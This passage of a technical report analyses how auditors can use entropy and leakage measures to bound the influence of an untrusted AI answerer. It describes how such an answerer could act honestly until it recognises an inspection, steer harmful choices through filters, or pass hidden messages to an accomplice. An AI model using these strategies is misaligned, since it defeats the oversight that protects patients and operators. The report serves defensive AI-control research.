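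An auditor might collect past answers and estimate their min-entropy instead of enforcing a floor. The natural estimate uses the share of the most frequent answer. If one rota makes up 99% of the log, a short log is enough to show that the min-entropy is low. Showing that it is high takes far more data, even when the answerer isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Adibi and Krysta (2026), in *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation*, proved that the number of samples needed to estimate min-entropy to a fixed accuracy grows in proportion to N log N. Shannon entropy needs only about N/log N samples, and earlier researchers had mistakenly claimed the same for min-entropy. Min-entropy is harder to estimate because one answer may be somewhat more likely than all the others, and the auditor doesn't know which. Even when all answers are equally likely, some turn up unusually often in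 a sample by chance, and more so when there are many answers. The sample must be large enough to tell the two cases apart.

Wang (2026), in *Optimal Min-Entropy Estimation with High Probability*, worked out how the number of samples needed also depends on accuracy and confidence. By his formulas, a method that estimates min-entropy to within half a bit, with 95% confidence, for every possible distribution over 1,024 rotas needs at least about 5,200 samples, and about a million are enough. A hospital that draws up a rota every ten nights would take more than 140 years to collect 5,200.

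Both results assume that all samples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, but an adversarial answerer can break that assumption. It can choose every rota at random until the inspection and then give the harmful one, so no number of earlier samples can distinguish it from an honest randomiser. Testing the answerer before relying on it doesn't help if it can recognise the test.

Current AI systems can sometimes tell when they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so an auditor can't rely on the model to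 reveal that it has noticed.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed findings. Researchers have trained a model to behave differently when it recognises a test, and one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to know it was being evaluated. But another group found that when reasoning models state that they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. It also isn't certain whether recognising a test makes a model look better or worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

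A min-entropy floor must hold even in the situation where the answerer most wants to deviate, and a log without that situation contains no evidence about it. If the auditor enforces the floor with a random draw from k options, no samples from the answerer are needed, because the randomiser sets the probability of 1/k.

The randomiser does need testing, and sampling suits it better, as long as nobody tampers with it. NIST SP 800-90B, the US standard for the noise sources behind random bit generators, requires an estimate of each source's min-entropy.

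An imperfect source can still supply nearly uniform bits. By the leftover hash lemma, which Wang cites, a source with b bits of min-entropy can supply b − 2 log₂(1/η) of them, where η is the largest error in the probability of any event. This error matters when the harm is rare. If harm is the probability of an accident, the error can add up to η to it, and an error of one in a thousand is a thousand times larger than a risk of one in a million. Drawing one of 32 rotas takes 5 uniform bits. To keep the error to 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, the source needs 5 + 60 = 65 bits of min-entropy.

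## What guessing entropy tells an auditor

A random draw limits harm even if nobody knows which answers are harmful. An auditor can also look for the harmful ones by examining possible answers before the answerer gives one. This is worth doing when staff must act on an answer as soon as it arrives. If they could wait, the auditor would need to examine only the answer given.

Suppose an operating theatre has six operations tomorrow. The checker accepts any order, so there are 6! = 720 valid answers. Some orders are dangerous for reasons the checker doesn't test, such as an infected patient coming just before one with a weak immune system. A senior nurse can recognise a dangerous order but needs ten minutes to review each one, so reviewing all 720 would take 120 hours. On 80% of days, the answerer has ordered the operations from shortest to longest. On the remaining days, it has picked uniformly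 at random from the other 719 orders.

The nurse should review the orders from most to least likely. If a less likely order comes before a more likely one, swapping them lowers the average number of reviews needed to reach the right one. Glaser, May and Nowakowski (2025), in *Super-Quadratic Quantum Speed-ups and Guessing Many Likely Keys*, describe the same procedure as the best one for a classical (non-quantum) computer guessing a cryptographic key. The average number of reviews under this procedure is the guessing entropy, G. The usual order is first on the nurse's list and the others have an average position of 361, so G = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 361 = 73 reviews, or about 12 hours.

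### The average and the chance of coverage

Working in advance, the nurse can't tell when she has reached the order that the answerer will give. She has to settle on a number of reviews, r, and the chance that they include the right order is

c(r) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_r.

After 73 reviews, this chance is 82%, barely more than the 80% after the first. To reach a given chance α, she should plan for a number of reviews equal to the *marginal guesswork*, the smallest r for which c(r) is at least α. It is 1 review for 80%, 361 for 90% and 685 for 99%.

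Guessing entropy combines all possible stopping points in one number. The answer in place i is still uncovered after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to i − 1 reviews, which makes i stages, so

G = (1 − c(0)) + (1 − c(1)) + … + (1 − c(N − 1)).

These terms never increase, so the chance of missing the answer after r reviews is at most G/(r + 1). This bound is weak. For r = 73 it is 98.6%, but the true chance is 18%.

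Smith noted that r guesses succeed with probability at most r times p₁. A min-entropy floor therefore makes advance review less useful, because it caps p₁. With a floor of 5 bits, p₁ is at most 1/32, so an auditor who reviews ten possible answers in advance will have reviewed the actual answer at most 10/32 of the time, or 31%.

### Massey's bounds

Massey proved that if the Shannon entropy H is at least 2 bits, then

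G ≥ 2^(H − 2) + 1.

The proof finds the highest entropy possible for a given average place A on the list. The distribution that reaches it is the geometric one, where each probability is 1 − 1/A times the one before. Call its probabilities qᵢ, and let p be any other distribution with the same average place. The argument that put Shannon entropy below the log-count also shows that the entropy of p is at most the sum of pᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ). Here log₂(1/qᵢ) is a constant plus a multiple of i, so the sum depends on p only through the average place. It therefore equals the entropy of the geometric distribution itself, which is

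log₂(A − 1) + A log₂(A/(A − 1)).

This entropy grows with A and is 2 bits at A = 2, so an entropy of 2 bits or more requires A ≥ 2. The second term shrinks as A grows and is 2 at A = 2. Therefore H ≤ log₂(A − 1) + 2, which rearranges to Massey's bound.

The bound works well when the answers are about equally likely. In Smith's example, a program reveals the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit number, which leaves 27 bits unknown. The bound is about 33.6 million guesses, and the true average is about 67.1 million. For the operating theatre, H is 2.62 bits and the bound is only 2.5 reviews, while the true average is 73.

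Massey also showed that H alone gives no upper bound on guessing entropy, using distributions that put most of the probability on one answer and spread the rest evenly over many others. The table gives four such distributions.

| Number of answers | Probability of the usual answer | Shannon entropy (bits) | Guessing entropy (guesses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1.13 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.21 | 51 |
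| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.031 | 501 |
| 100,000,000 | 99.99% | 0.0041 | 5,001 |

From one row to the next, the total probability of the unusual answers falls by a factor of ten, but there are a hundred times as many of them. The entropy falls towards zero while the average number of guesses grows without limit.

An upper bound does exist if the auditor also knows N. Sason (2019) cites one by McEliece and Yu, which amounts to

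G ≤ 1 + H × (N − 1)/(2 log₂ N).

Any distribution with its probabilities in descending order is a mixture of even choices among the first k answers, for various k. An even choice among k answers has G = (k + 1)/2 and H = log₂ k, and it satisfies the bound because (k − 1)/log₂ k increases with k. The mixture's guessing entropy is the average of the separate guessing entropies, and its Shannon entropy is at least the average of the separate Shannon entropies, so it satisfies the bound too. For the theatre, the limit is about 100 reviews.

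Shannon entropy gives little weight to unlikely answers, but these are the ones that make a search long. The Rényi entropy of order 1/2 gives them more. Glaser (2025), in *Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen*, cites a 1996 result by Arikan that bounds the expected number of guesses in terms of this entropy. Let

R = (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_N)²,

whose logarithm is the entropy of order 1/2. The first i answers are all at least as likely as answer i, so i is at most the sum of √(pⱼ/pᵢ) over all j. Multiplying by pᵢ and adding up gives G ≤ R. In the other direction, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives G ≥ R/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). These limits are 23 and 166 reviews for the theatre.

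### Entropy and marginal guesswork

Shannon entropy does not reliably predict marginal guesswork, the number of reviews an auditor needs for a set chance of coverage. Pliam (1998), in *The Disparity between Work and Entropy in Cryptology*, called it a common misconception that entropy indicates the work in a search. In 2000 he showed that the gap between Shannon entropy and the logarithm of marginal guesswork can be arbitrarily large, so neither can bound the other in general.

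Shannon entropy can both overstate and understate how many reviews an auditor needs, even for a single distribution. Suppose one answer has probability 1/2 and 2⁴⁰ unusual answers share the rest evenly. The Shannon entropy is 21 bits. One review gives a 50% chance of coverage, while a uniform distribution with the same entropy would need about a million. For a 60% chance, the auditor must also review a fifth of the unusual answers, about 220 billion. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 37.7, far above 21. Both gaps grow as the number of unusual answers increases.

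Glaser describes the result as ruling out any bound in terms of Shannon entropy alone. A crude upper bound exists if it may also depend on the target α. Shannon entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), so answers for which this term is at least H/(1 − α) have a total probability of at most 1 − α. The remaining answers have a total probability of at least α, and there are fewer than 2^(H/(1 − α)) of them because each has a probability above 2^(−H/(1 − α)). For the theatre and a target of 99%, this limit is about 2²⁶² reviews, although the hospital has only 720 orders to examine. Glaser's own contribution is an asymptotic formula for a fixed target, which also uses the variance of log₂(1/p).

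### Guessing keys after a side-channel attack

Guessing entropy has a clearer use when the secret was chosen at random and the guesser is the attacker. A side-channel attack extracts a cryptographic key from physical traces of a computation, such as its running time or power consumption. In *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007), Boris Köpf and David Basin modelled an attacker who sends messages to the device, using earlier measurements to pick each new message. Each measurement rules out some keys. The attacker then tries the remaining keys without the device, and the remaining guessing entropy is a lower bound on the expected number of tries.

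One of their examples has four keys and three possible measurements. The first separates key 1 from the others, the second separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the third separates key 4 from the others. If the keys are equally likely, the guessing entropy is 2.5 before any measurement. An attacker who starts by separating the pairs has two keys left and needs 1.5 guesses on average, and one more measurement then identifies the key. An attacker who starts by separating key 1 from the others still needs 1.75 guesses on average.

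Köpf and Basin calculated this remaining effort for the best attack of each length, and proved that it never rises as the attacker takes more measurements. A designer can therefore see how many measurements a device withstands before its key becomes too easy to find. Köpf and Basin also used Shannon entropy and marginal guesswork in this way, and defined a worst-case version of guessing entropy for the keys that are easiest to guess. In the example, the worst-case value is 1.5 guesses after the attacker separates the pairs, but only 1 after it separates key 1, because an attacker facing an owner with key 1 finds the key on the first guess.

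Later evaluations apply guessing entropy to full keys, which have far too many possible values to list. *GE vs GM* (Rădulescu, Popescu and Choudary, 2022) describes a 2015 algorithm that estimates the guessing entropy left in a full key for the encryption standard AES by combining what the attack revealed about each byte.

### When the answerer can avoid the guesser

A device's key stays the same during the attack, but in the operating theatre the nurse is guessing what an untrusted answerer has chosen, and the answerer can change the answer in response to her list.

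Alvim and colleagues assume that the guesser knows the distribution. Suppose the nurse ranks the orders by last year's frequencies, but the answerer now gives the order she ranks last 80% of the time and each of the others equally often. The guessing entropy is still 73, because the formula sorts the answers by their new probabilities. But the nurse is using the old list, where the answer's average place is 0.8 × 720 + 0.2 × 360 = 648.

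An answerer that knows the nurse's list can always give the order she put last. She then needs all 720 reviews to reach it, even though the answerer's guessing entropy is 1 because it always gives the same answer. In general, the worst case is N reviews, and the logarithm of N is the log-count. If proofs can be any length, the worst case has no limit, even when an answerer's past proofs follow a geometric distribution that needs only two reviews on average.

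The nurse can do better by shuffling the list and keeping it secret. Every order then has an average place of (N + 1)/2, or 360.5, whatever the answerer does. The answerer can guarantee the same average by choosing evenly among all the orders, so neither side can improve on it. *Brute force searching, the typical set and Guesswork* (Christiansen, Duffy and colleagues, 2013) notes that an even choice maximises the difficulty for a guesser who knows the list of possible words. Secrecy therefore halves the worst case but leaves it proportional to the number of orders.

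*Guesswork Subject to a Total Entropy Budget* (Rezaee, Beirami and colleagues, 2017) studies a guesser's task when the secret's total entropy is limited. Limiting the answerer's entropy this way wouldn't help much because, by Massey's construction, it doesn't cap the average number of guesses. An answerer held to a quarter of a bit could still give one answer 99% of the time and spread the rest evenly over 9,999 others, which takes 51 guesses on average. Within the same limit, the answerer could make the search even longer by using more answers.

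### What the first r reviews establish

The value of a partly finished review depends on what controls the answerer's choice. If theatre staff use whatever they receive, the table gives the chance that the nurse has examined the order that arrives.

| Orders examined | Past frequencies still hold | Strategic answerer, secret random list | Strategic answerer, known list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 82% | 10% | 0% |
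| 361 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 685 | 99% | 95% | 0% |
| 720 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If staff reject every order the nurse hasn't examined and approved, she can claim safety after any number of reviews, because no unexamined order can reach a patient and the harm is at most that of the worst order she approved. This claim holds however often the answerer gives each order, but her judgements must be correct for tomorrow's patients, and each approval must cover everything in the answer that can affect them. If she examined only the order of the operations and the answer also sets their starting times, her approval doesn't cover those times.

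The frequencies affect how often staff reject an order under this rule. If the answerer is honest and keeps to its habits, staff reject a fraction 1 − c(r) of its orders, so the hospital can use the marginal guesswork to work out how many reviews it needs to keep rejections rare. With one approved order, staff reject 20% of the answers, and with 685 they reject just under 1%. If the theatre can wait ten minutes, the nurse can examine an unfamiliar order when it arrives instead of rejecting it. An adversarial answerer can still give an unfamiliar order every day, causing a delay if the nurse examines it or a rejection if staff reject it outright, so the hospital needs a safe fallback.

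Without the rule, she can claim nothing about an answerer that knows her list. Suppose she has examined 719 orders and found them all harmless. The lottery would pick the remaining order only once in 720 days on average, but the answerer can give it tomorrow. Her findings also don't improve the bound from counting, which is that the largest harm is at most N times the average, because the one remaining order could account for all the harm.

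## Answers that pass through noise or a filter

Theatre staff either use the answerer's order exactly as written or reject it. In other systems, a filter may rewrite an answer, alter it at random or sometimes block it, so the answerer controls only how likely each output is.

Suppose the answerer chooses which of two doctors, 0 or 1, works on the night of an inspection. To make steering harder, the hospital swaps the doctors with probability 10%, using a random source that the answerer can't predict. A *channel* is a table that gives the probability of each output for each input. For this filter it is:

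| | Doctor 0 on the ward | Doctor 1 on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer picks doctor 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Answerer picks doctor 1 | 10% | 90% |

### Three measures of a filtered choice

The log-count ignores the filter. There are two answers, so it is 1 bit.

Shannon capacity, the largest mutual information between answer and output, takes the filter into account. Even when the answer is known, the hospital's possible swap leaves 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty about the output. The output's entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when both doctors are equally likely, so the capacity is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

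To find the *min-capacity*, take the highest probability that any answer gives to each output, and let S be the sum of these probabilities. The min-capacity is log₂ S. In the example, the highest probability for each doctor is 0.9, so S = 1.8 and the min-capacity is about 0.85 bits. Braun and colleagues proved that S is the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise someone's chance of guessing the answer in one try. The chance always rises by this full factor when the answers are equally likely, which in the example takes it from 50% to 90%.

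| Probability of a swap | Log-count (bits) | Shannon capacity (bits) | Min-capacity (bits) | Answerer's chance of getting the doctor it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 90% |
| 25% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 75% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 60% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Shannon capacity measures how much a sender can convey reliably over many uses, and it falls faster with noise than the answerer's control over a single inspection does. If 40% of answers are swapped, the answerer can still raise the chance of its preferred doctor from 50% to 60%, a relative increase of 20%, which min-capacity gives exactly. The Shannon capacity is only 0.03 bits, and an auditor who read that as a limit on steering would expect an increase of at most 2%.

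The three measures always stand in the same order:

Shannon capacity ≤ min-capacity ≤ log-count.

The right-hand inequality, S ≤ N, holds because M_y is at most the sum of the probabilities that the N answers give to output y. Each answer's probabilities add up to 1, so adding these sums over all outputs gives N.

The left-hand inequality follows from comparing the outputs with a distribution that gives each output y probability M_y/S. No answer makes any output more than S times as likely as it is under this distribution. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability given the answer and its overall probability. Replacing the overall probabilities with any other distribution can only raise this average, by the same argument that bounded Shannon entropy by the log-count. If the replacement is M_y/S, no ratio exceeds S, so the mutual information is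 at most log₂ S.

A deterministic filter turns each answer into one fixed output. Every possible output then has M_y = 1, so S is the number of possible outputs. The Shannon capacity is also log₂ S, as Malacaria noted for programs without randomness. All three measures therefore agree, provided that the log-count is taken over outputs rather than answers. If a filter overwrites the last two nights of the ten-night rota with fixed names, 1,024 answers become 256 outputs, and each measure gives 8 bits.

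The measures differ far more for a filter that blocks answers at random. Suppose the hospital discards the rota half the time and uses an emergency rota staffed by agency doctors instead. The log-count of the answers is still 10 bits, but the Shannon capacity falls to 5 bits because only half of the rotas get through. The highest probability is 1/2 for each of the 1,024 rotas and for the emergency rota, so S = 512.5. The min-capacity is therefore about 9.0 bits, only about 1 bit less than without the filter.

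### What an observer can gain

Min-capacity assumes an observer who wants to guess the input exactly, in one try. Other observers may benefit from a partial or approximate guess. A *gain function* g(w, i) represents an observer's goal as the amount they gain from taking action w when the input is i.

*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a database with a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users. A program picks a user at random and reveals that user's name and password. An observer who wants the whole database gains 1 for guessing every password correctly and 0 otherwise, and the output raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. An observer who will accept any user's password gains 1 for a correct pair of name and password, and the chance rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances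 increase by a factor of 2¹⁰. For an observer who wants one particular user's password, the chance only roughly doubles, because the program usually reveals someone else's.

A gain function can also give more weight to some correct guesses than to others. Alvim and colleagues consider a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people who have cancer and 7% of people who don't. If one person in 125 has cancer, "no cancer" is the best guess whatever the result, so the test doesn't improve the chance of a correct guess. But suppose a correct guess of "cancer" has a gain of 1 and a correct guess of "no cancer" has a gain of 1/124. Without the test, either guess has an expected gain of 1/125. With the test, it is best to guess what the result indicates, and the expected gain is 1.83/125.

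The sum of the highest probabilities for this test is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83, which is the same factor. The agreement comes from the choice of weights, which exactly offset the rarity of cancer. Alvim and colleagues proved that for every channel and every prior that gives each input a positive probability, some gain function reaches the min-capacity in this way. No gain function without negative values can exceed it. Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, call this limit the "miracle" theorem:

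*For every prior and every non-negative gain function, seeing the output multiplies the observer's expected gain by at most 2 to the power of the min-capacity.*

To prove it, let πᵢ be the prior probability of input i and C(y|i) the probability that input i produces output y. Before seeing anything, the observer picks the action with the highest expected gain,

V = the largest, over all actions w, of π₁ g(w, 1) + … + π_N g(w, N).

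After seeing the output, the observer can pick a different action for each y. The contribution of output y to the new expected gain is

the largest, over all actions w, of π₁ C(y|1) g(w, 1) + … + π_N C(y|N) g(w, N).

Replacing every C(y|i) with M_y, its highest value for that output, makes no term smaller, because the gains are non-negative. Factoring out M_y leaves V, so output y contributes at most M_y × V. The sum over all outputs is therefore at most S × V, where S is 2 to the power of the min-capacity.

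An auditor can therefore put an upper bound on what an accomplice gains without knowing what the accomplice wants or already knows. For example, the 10% swap multiplies the expected gain of any observer with non-negative gains by at most 1.8. The theorem also implies that seeing the output can't multiply an observer's chance of success by more than S when they get several guesses, although that chance may be higher than with one guess both before and after they see it.

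### Secrets behind the answer

An accomplice may be less interested in the answer than in a secret the answerer knows. The answerer's rule for turning that secret into an answer is also a channel, and its output passes through the filter. Alvim and colleagues proved that the min-capacity of two channels in a row is at most the smaller of their min-capacities. The filter's min-capacity therefore limits how much of the secret can leak to the accomplice, whatever code the two have agreed on.

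The limit holds even for facts that the system never handles. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) describes a user whose one-letter password is A, B or C with equal probability. The user must change it, and picks one of the other two letters at random. During the next login, someone looking over the user's shoulder glimpses one of the two letters that the user did not type, each with probability 1/2.

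For each letter, the highest probability of being the one glimpsed is 1/2, so S = 1.5. The chance of guessing the new password rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But the user still has the old password on another account, and the glimpsed letter is the old password half the time. Although the user never typed the old password, the chance of guessing it also rises from 1/3 to 1/2, the full factor of 1.5 that the theorem allows. A user who could choose any of the three letters at random, including the current one, would reveal nothing about the old password.

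### Measuring the gain as a difference

The theorem limits the ratio of the observer's gain after seeing the output to the gain before, but sometimes the difference between them matters more. In the password database, the chance of guessing all the passwords and the chance of naming some user's password rise by the same factor, but the first rises by less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ and the second by 0.999.

If an auditor knows the gain beforehand, V, and no gain is negative, the theorem limits the difference to (S − 1) × V. It gives no limit when gains can be negative. Suppose the accomplice can bet on which doctor the answerer picked, winning £1 if right and losing £1 if wrong. If the answerer picks either doctor with equal probability, the expected gain is £0 before seeing the output. Afterwards it is 0.9 − 0.1 = £0.80, which can't be reached by multiplying £0 by any factor. The proof fails for negative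 gains because it replaces C(y|i) with a larger number, which lowers a negative term.

Alvim and colleagues show that two familiar measures are differences of this type. For guessing entropy, the observer lists all the possible inputs, and the gain is minus the true input's position in the list. For Shannon entropy, the observer states a probability for every input, and the gain is the logarithm of the probability stated for the true one. These gains are never positive, so the theorem covers neither measure. Suppose the secret is one of a million equally likely values, and the output reveals which half contains it. The min-capacity is 1 bit, but the output saves 250,000 guesses on average. With two million values, it saves 500,000.

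A different calculation does limit such differences if the prior is known and the gains have a limited range. For each output, it takes half the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs' probabilities from their prior values. Alvim and colleagues proved that the average over the outputs is the largest possible increase in expected gain when the gains from any one action differ by at most 1. With two equally likely doctors and a 10% chance of a swap, each output moves the probabilities from 50% each to 90% and 10%, so the limit is 0.4. The bet's gains range from −£1 to £1, a difference of 2, so the limit doubles to the £0.80 found above.

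The worst prior for a difference is harder to find. Braun and colleagues proved that the chance of guessing the input in one try rises most when some of the inputs are equally likely and the others never occur. In one three-input channel that Alvim and colleagues analyse, the rise is 0.33 when all three inputs are equally likely, but the largest rise is 0.4, when only two of them occur. Deciding whether the largest rise reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large channel. Min-capacity is easy to calculate because it requires only the largest number in each column.

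### Harm from steering through a filter

An auditor worried about influence needs a limit on the answerer's effect rather than on an observer's gain. Replacing probabilities with their highest values, as before, gives such a limit. The derivation is this report's own.

Let h_y be the harm from output y, which is never negative. However the answerer chooses, the probability of output y is an average of the probabilities that the separate answers give it, so it can't exceed M_y. The expected harm is therefore at most the sum of M_y h_y over all outputs. Take as the baseline the distribution that gives each output the probability

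b_y = M_y / S,

in proportion to its highest achievable probability. Since M_y = S × b_y, it follows that

worst expected harm ≤ 2^(min-capacity) × expected harm under this baseline.

In the one-bit example, each doctor has baseline probability 0.9/1.8 = 1/2. If doctor 1 causes a harm of 1 and doctor 2 causes none, the baseline harm is 1/2 and the bound is 1.8 × 1/2 = 0.9. The answerer reaches this bound by always picking doctor 1. The bound is always exact when only one output is harmful. When several are harmful, it can be higher than the true value, because the answerer may be unable to make all of them likely at once. For example, if both doctors cause a harm of 1, the bound is 1.8 but the true value is 1. Without a filter, every M_y is 1 and the bound is N times the average harm.

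The answerer may be unable to produce the baseline distribution over outputs. When the hospital discards half of all rotas, the emergency rota turns up half the time whatever the answerer does, but its baseline probability is 1 in 1,025. Staff who want to estimate the baseline harm must therefore draw outputs directly from the baseline.

If they feed random answers through the filter instead, they need a different factor, which is the largest value of M_y divided by the probability of output y in their trial. Each of the 1,024 rotas then has a probability of 1/2,048, which the answerer can raise to 1/2, so the factor is 1,024 instead of 512.5. If one rota is harmful, the risk is at most 1/2 by both calculations, since 1,024/2,048 and 512.5/1,025 are equal.

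Min-capacity alone also doesn't show whether a filter blocks the right answers. Suppose one of the 1,024 rotas is harmful, and the filter replaces it with the harmless emergency rota 99% of the time. The highest probability is 0.01 for the harmful rota, 0.99 for the emergency rota and still 1 for each of the other 1,023, so S = 1,024 and the min-capacity is 10 bits, the same as with no filter. But the filter cuts the answerer's chance of causing harm from 100% to 1%. This improvement appears in the baseline, where the harmful rota's probability falls from 1/1,024 to 0.01/1,024. An auditor comparing two filters therefore has to compare S multiplied by the baseline harm.

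### Other observers and other baselines

Researchers outside quantitative information flow arrived at the same formula from a different model of the observer. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2020), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, defined *maximal leakage* as the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the observer's chance of correctly guessing some function of the input, which may be randomized. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, measured the observer's success by applying a gain function to the probability of a correct guess, and showed that maximal leakage is still an upper limit on the leakage measured this way.

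Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024), in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow*, point out that maximal leakage equals min-capacity, so letting the observer guess randomised functions adds no risk beyond what the miracle theorem already covers. They extend the model to observers who judge an action by transforming each gain with a function f, averaging the results and applying the inverse of f to the average. With a suitable f, rare large gains count for more than they would in an ordinary average. They found the largest possible leakage only for some classes of f, so an auditor can't assume that min-capacity covers every observer of this kind.

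They also restate a result about observers who care only about the most revealing output. The miracle theorem averages over outputs, so a single output can raise the expected gain by a factor of more than S. Suppose the answerer picks doctor 1 only 1% of the time, and an accomplice gains only if the answerer picked doctor 1. There is then a 10% chance that the doctors are swapped. If doctor 1 turns up on the ward, the probability that the answerer picked doctor 1 rises from 1% to 8.3%, which is more than eight times as high, although S is 1.8.

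The limit for a single output is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same output under two different answers. *Local differential privacy*, a guarantee used when people randomise their own data before handing it over, restricts this ratio. For the 10% swap, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, or 3.17 bits.

The same ratio limits steering when nobody knows how an honest answerer would behave. Under any baseline distribution of answers, output y is at least as likely as under the answer that makes it least likely, and an adversarial answerer can't raise its probability above M_y. Steering through the 10% swap therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 9, whichever honest answerer is the baseline. It reaches this limit when the honest answerer always picks the harmless doctor, because the swap still puts the harmful doctor on the ward 10% of the time and an adversary can raise that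 to 90%. If some answer can never lead to a given harmful output, as with the rotas the hospital discards half the time, the ratio is infinite and gives no limit.

### What the answerer knows about the filter

All of these figures are for an answerer that can't predict the swaps. An answerer that can predict them names the other doctor whenever a swap is coming, so it always gets the doctor it wants. The capacity is then 1 bit, as if there were no filter.

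To allow for such knowledge, each row of the channel's table should represent a *policy*, a rule that fixes an answer for everything the answerer might observe. For example, a filter might output the XOR of the answer and a fair coin toss. An answerer that can't see the coin has two policies, always 0 and always 1. Both produce each output half the time, so the capacity is 0 bits by either measure. An answerer that sees the coin can also copy it, which always produces 0, or give its opposite, which always produces 1. Adding these two policies to the table raises the capacity to 1 bit by either measure.

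Observing a single bit added one bit of capacity here, but knowledge can add more Shannon capacity than the number of bits it contains. Suppose a system accepts a million-bit message together with a guess at a random 50-bit password. It outputs the message if the guess is right and only zeros otherwise.

| What the sender knows | Shannon capacity (bits) | Min-capacity (bits) | Highest chance of delivering a chosen message |
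|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the password | About one billionth | About 999,950 | 1 in 2⁵⁰ |
| 40 bits of the password | About 977 | About 999,990 | 1 in 1,024 |
| The whole password | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Without the password, a guess is right about once in a quadrillion attempts, so the Shannon capacity is a million bits multiplied by 2⁻⁵⁰. Learning the 50-bit password raises the capacity to a million bits. The answerer might find the password in a log or a configuration file, so an auditor who assumes the answerer doesn't have it could greatly underestimate the capacity. The calculation has to account for whatever the answerer may know, including the filter's code and any random numbers the answerer can read or predict.

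Min-capacity rises by only 50 bits because of a general rule, again derived here. Learning which of n possible facts is true adds at most log₂ n bits to the answerer's min-capacity. For any output y, the highest probability the informed answerer can give it is a sum of n terms, one for each fact. An answerer that doesn't know the fact can act as if the fact with the largest term were true, which achieves at least 1/n of the sum. Knowledge therefore multiplies each M_y by at most n, which gives the bound.

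The figure for a sender without the password is nearly a million bits, even though the sender has little chance of delivering a chosen message, because it compares that chance with the message's baseline probability. The baseline spreads its probability over about 2^1,000,000 messages, so even a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance is far higher. An auditor who knows which messages would do harm can use the last column of the table, where the risk is small until the sender learns most of the password.

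Leakage also depends on what the accomplice knows. If the accomplice can read the hospital's record of its swaps, they can work out which doctor the answerer picked. The record is then part of the output, and the capacity for leakage is 1 bit even if the answerer can't predict any of the swaps. The answerer's influence over who works on the night of the inspection is still limited to 90%.

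## Adding up over many questions

A hospital that uses an answerer for one rota will probably use it for many other questions. The answerer can coordinate its choices across all of them, so the auditor needs a figure for how much choice it has over the whole series.

### A fixed list of questions

Suppose the hospital asks ten questions that it fixed in advance, and each has eight valid answers with different effects. A *transcript* is the complete record of questions and answers. There are 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ possible transcripts, or about a billion. The log-count is therefore 30 bits, which is the sum of the ten questions' log-counts of 3 bits each.

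This sum is an upper limit, because a rule that links the questions can only remove transcripts. If the checker also rejects any transcript that gives the same answer twice in a row, 8 × 7⁹ transcripts remain, or about 28.3 bits. The limit still holds even if cooperating copies of the answerer handle the questions.

Answers that have the same effect on the ward today still count separately if they could stand for different letters in a message that an accomplice assembles at the end of the series of questions.

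The counting bound limits the worst transcript's harm to 2³⁰ times the average over all transcripts. If each answer does its own separate harm and the total is the sum, the factor is at most 8, because the worst answer to each question does at most 8 times that question's average harm. The factor can reach 2³⁰ when harm depends on the combination of answers, for example if the ten answers together spell a 30-bit code and only one code opens the drug store.

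### When later questions depend on earlier answers

Suppose the answerer first chooses which of two wards admits a patient, and then chooses a bed there. The checker accepts any free bed.

| First answer | Free beds | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical ward | 8 | 8 |
| Medical ward | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 10 |

The log-count of the 10 possible transcripts is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Adding the largest log-count at each stage gives 1 + 3 = 4 bits, which is safe but too high, because it allows for 16 transcripts. Other sums are too low. An auditor who has only seen patients go to the medical ward would add 1 bit for the ward and 1 bit for the bed, getting 2 bits, and one who averages the log-counts of the two wards' beds would get 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

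For a longer tree, the auditor can count transcripts by working backwards from the end. To find how many can follow from any point, the auditor adds up how many can follow each answer available there.

This method assumes a fixed rule determines each question from the earlier answers. If the questioner also makes choices, the auditor shouldn't attribute them to the answerer. For example, suppose a nurse asks one of two yes-or-no questions. Four transcripts are possible, but whichever question she asks, the answerer can choose between only two replies, which is 1 bit of choice.

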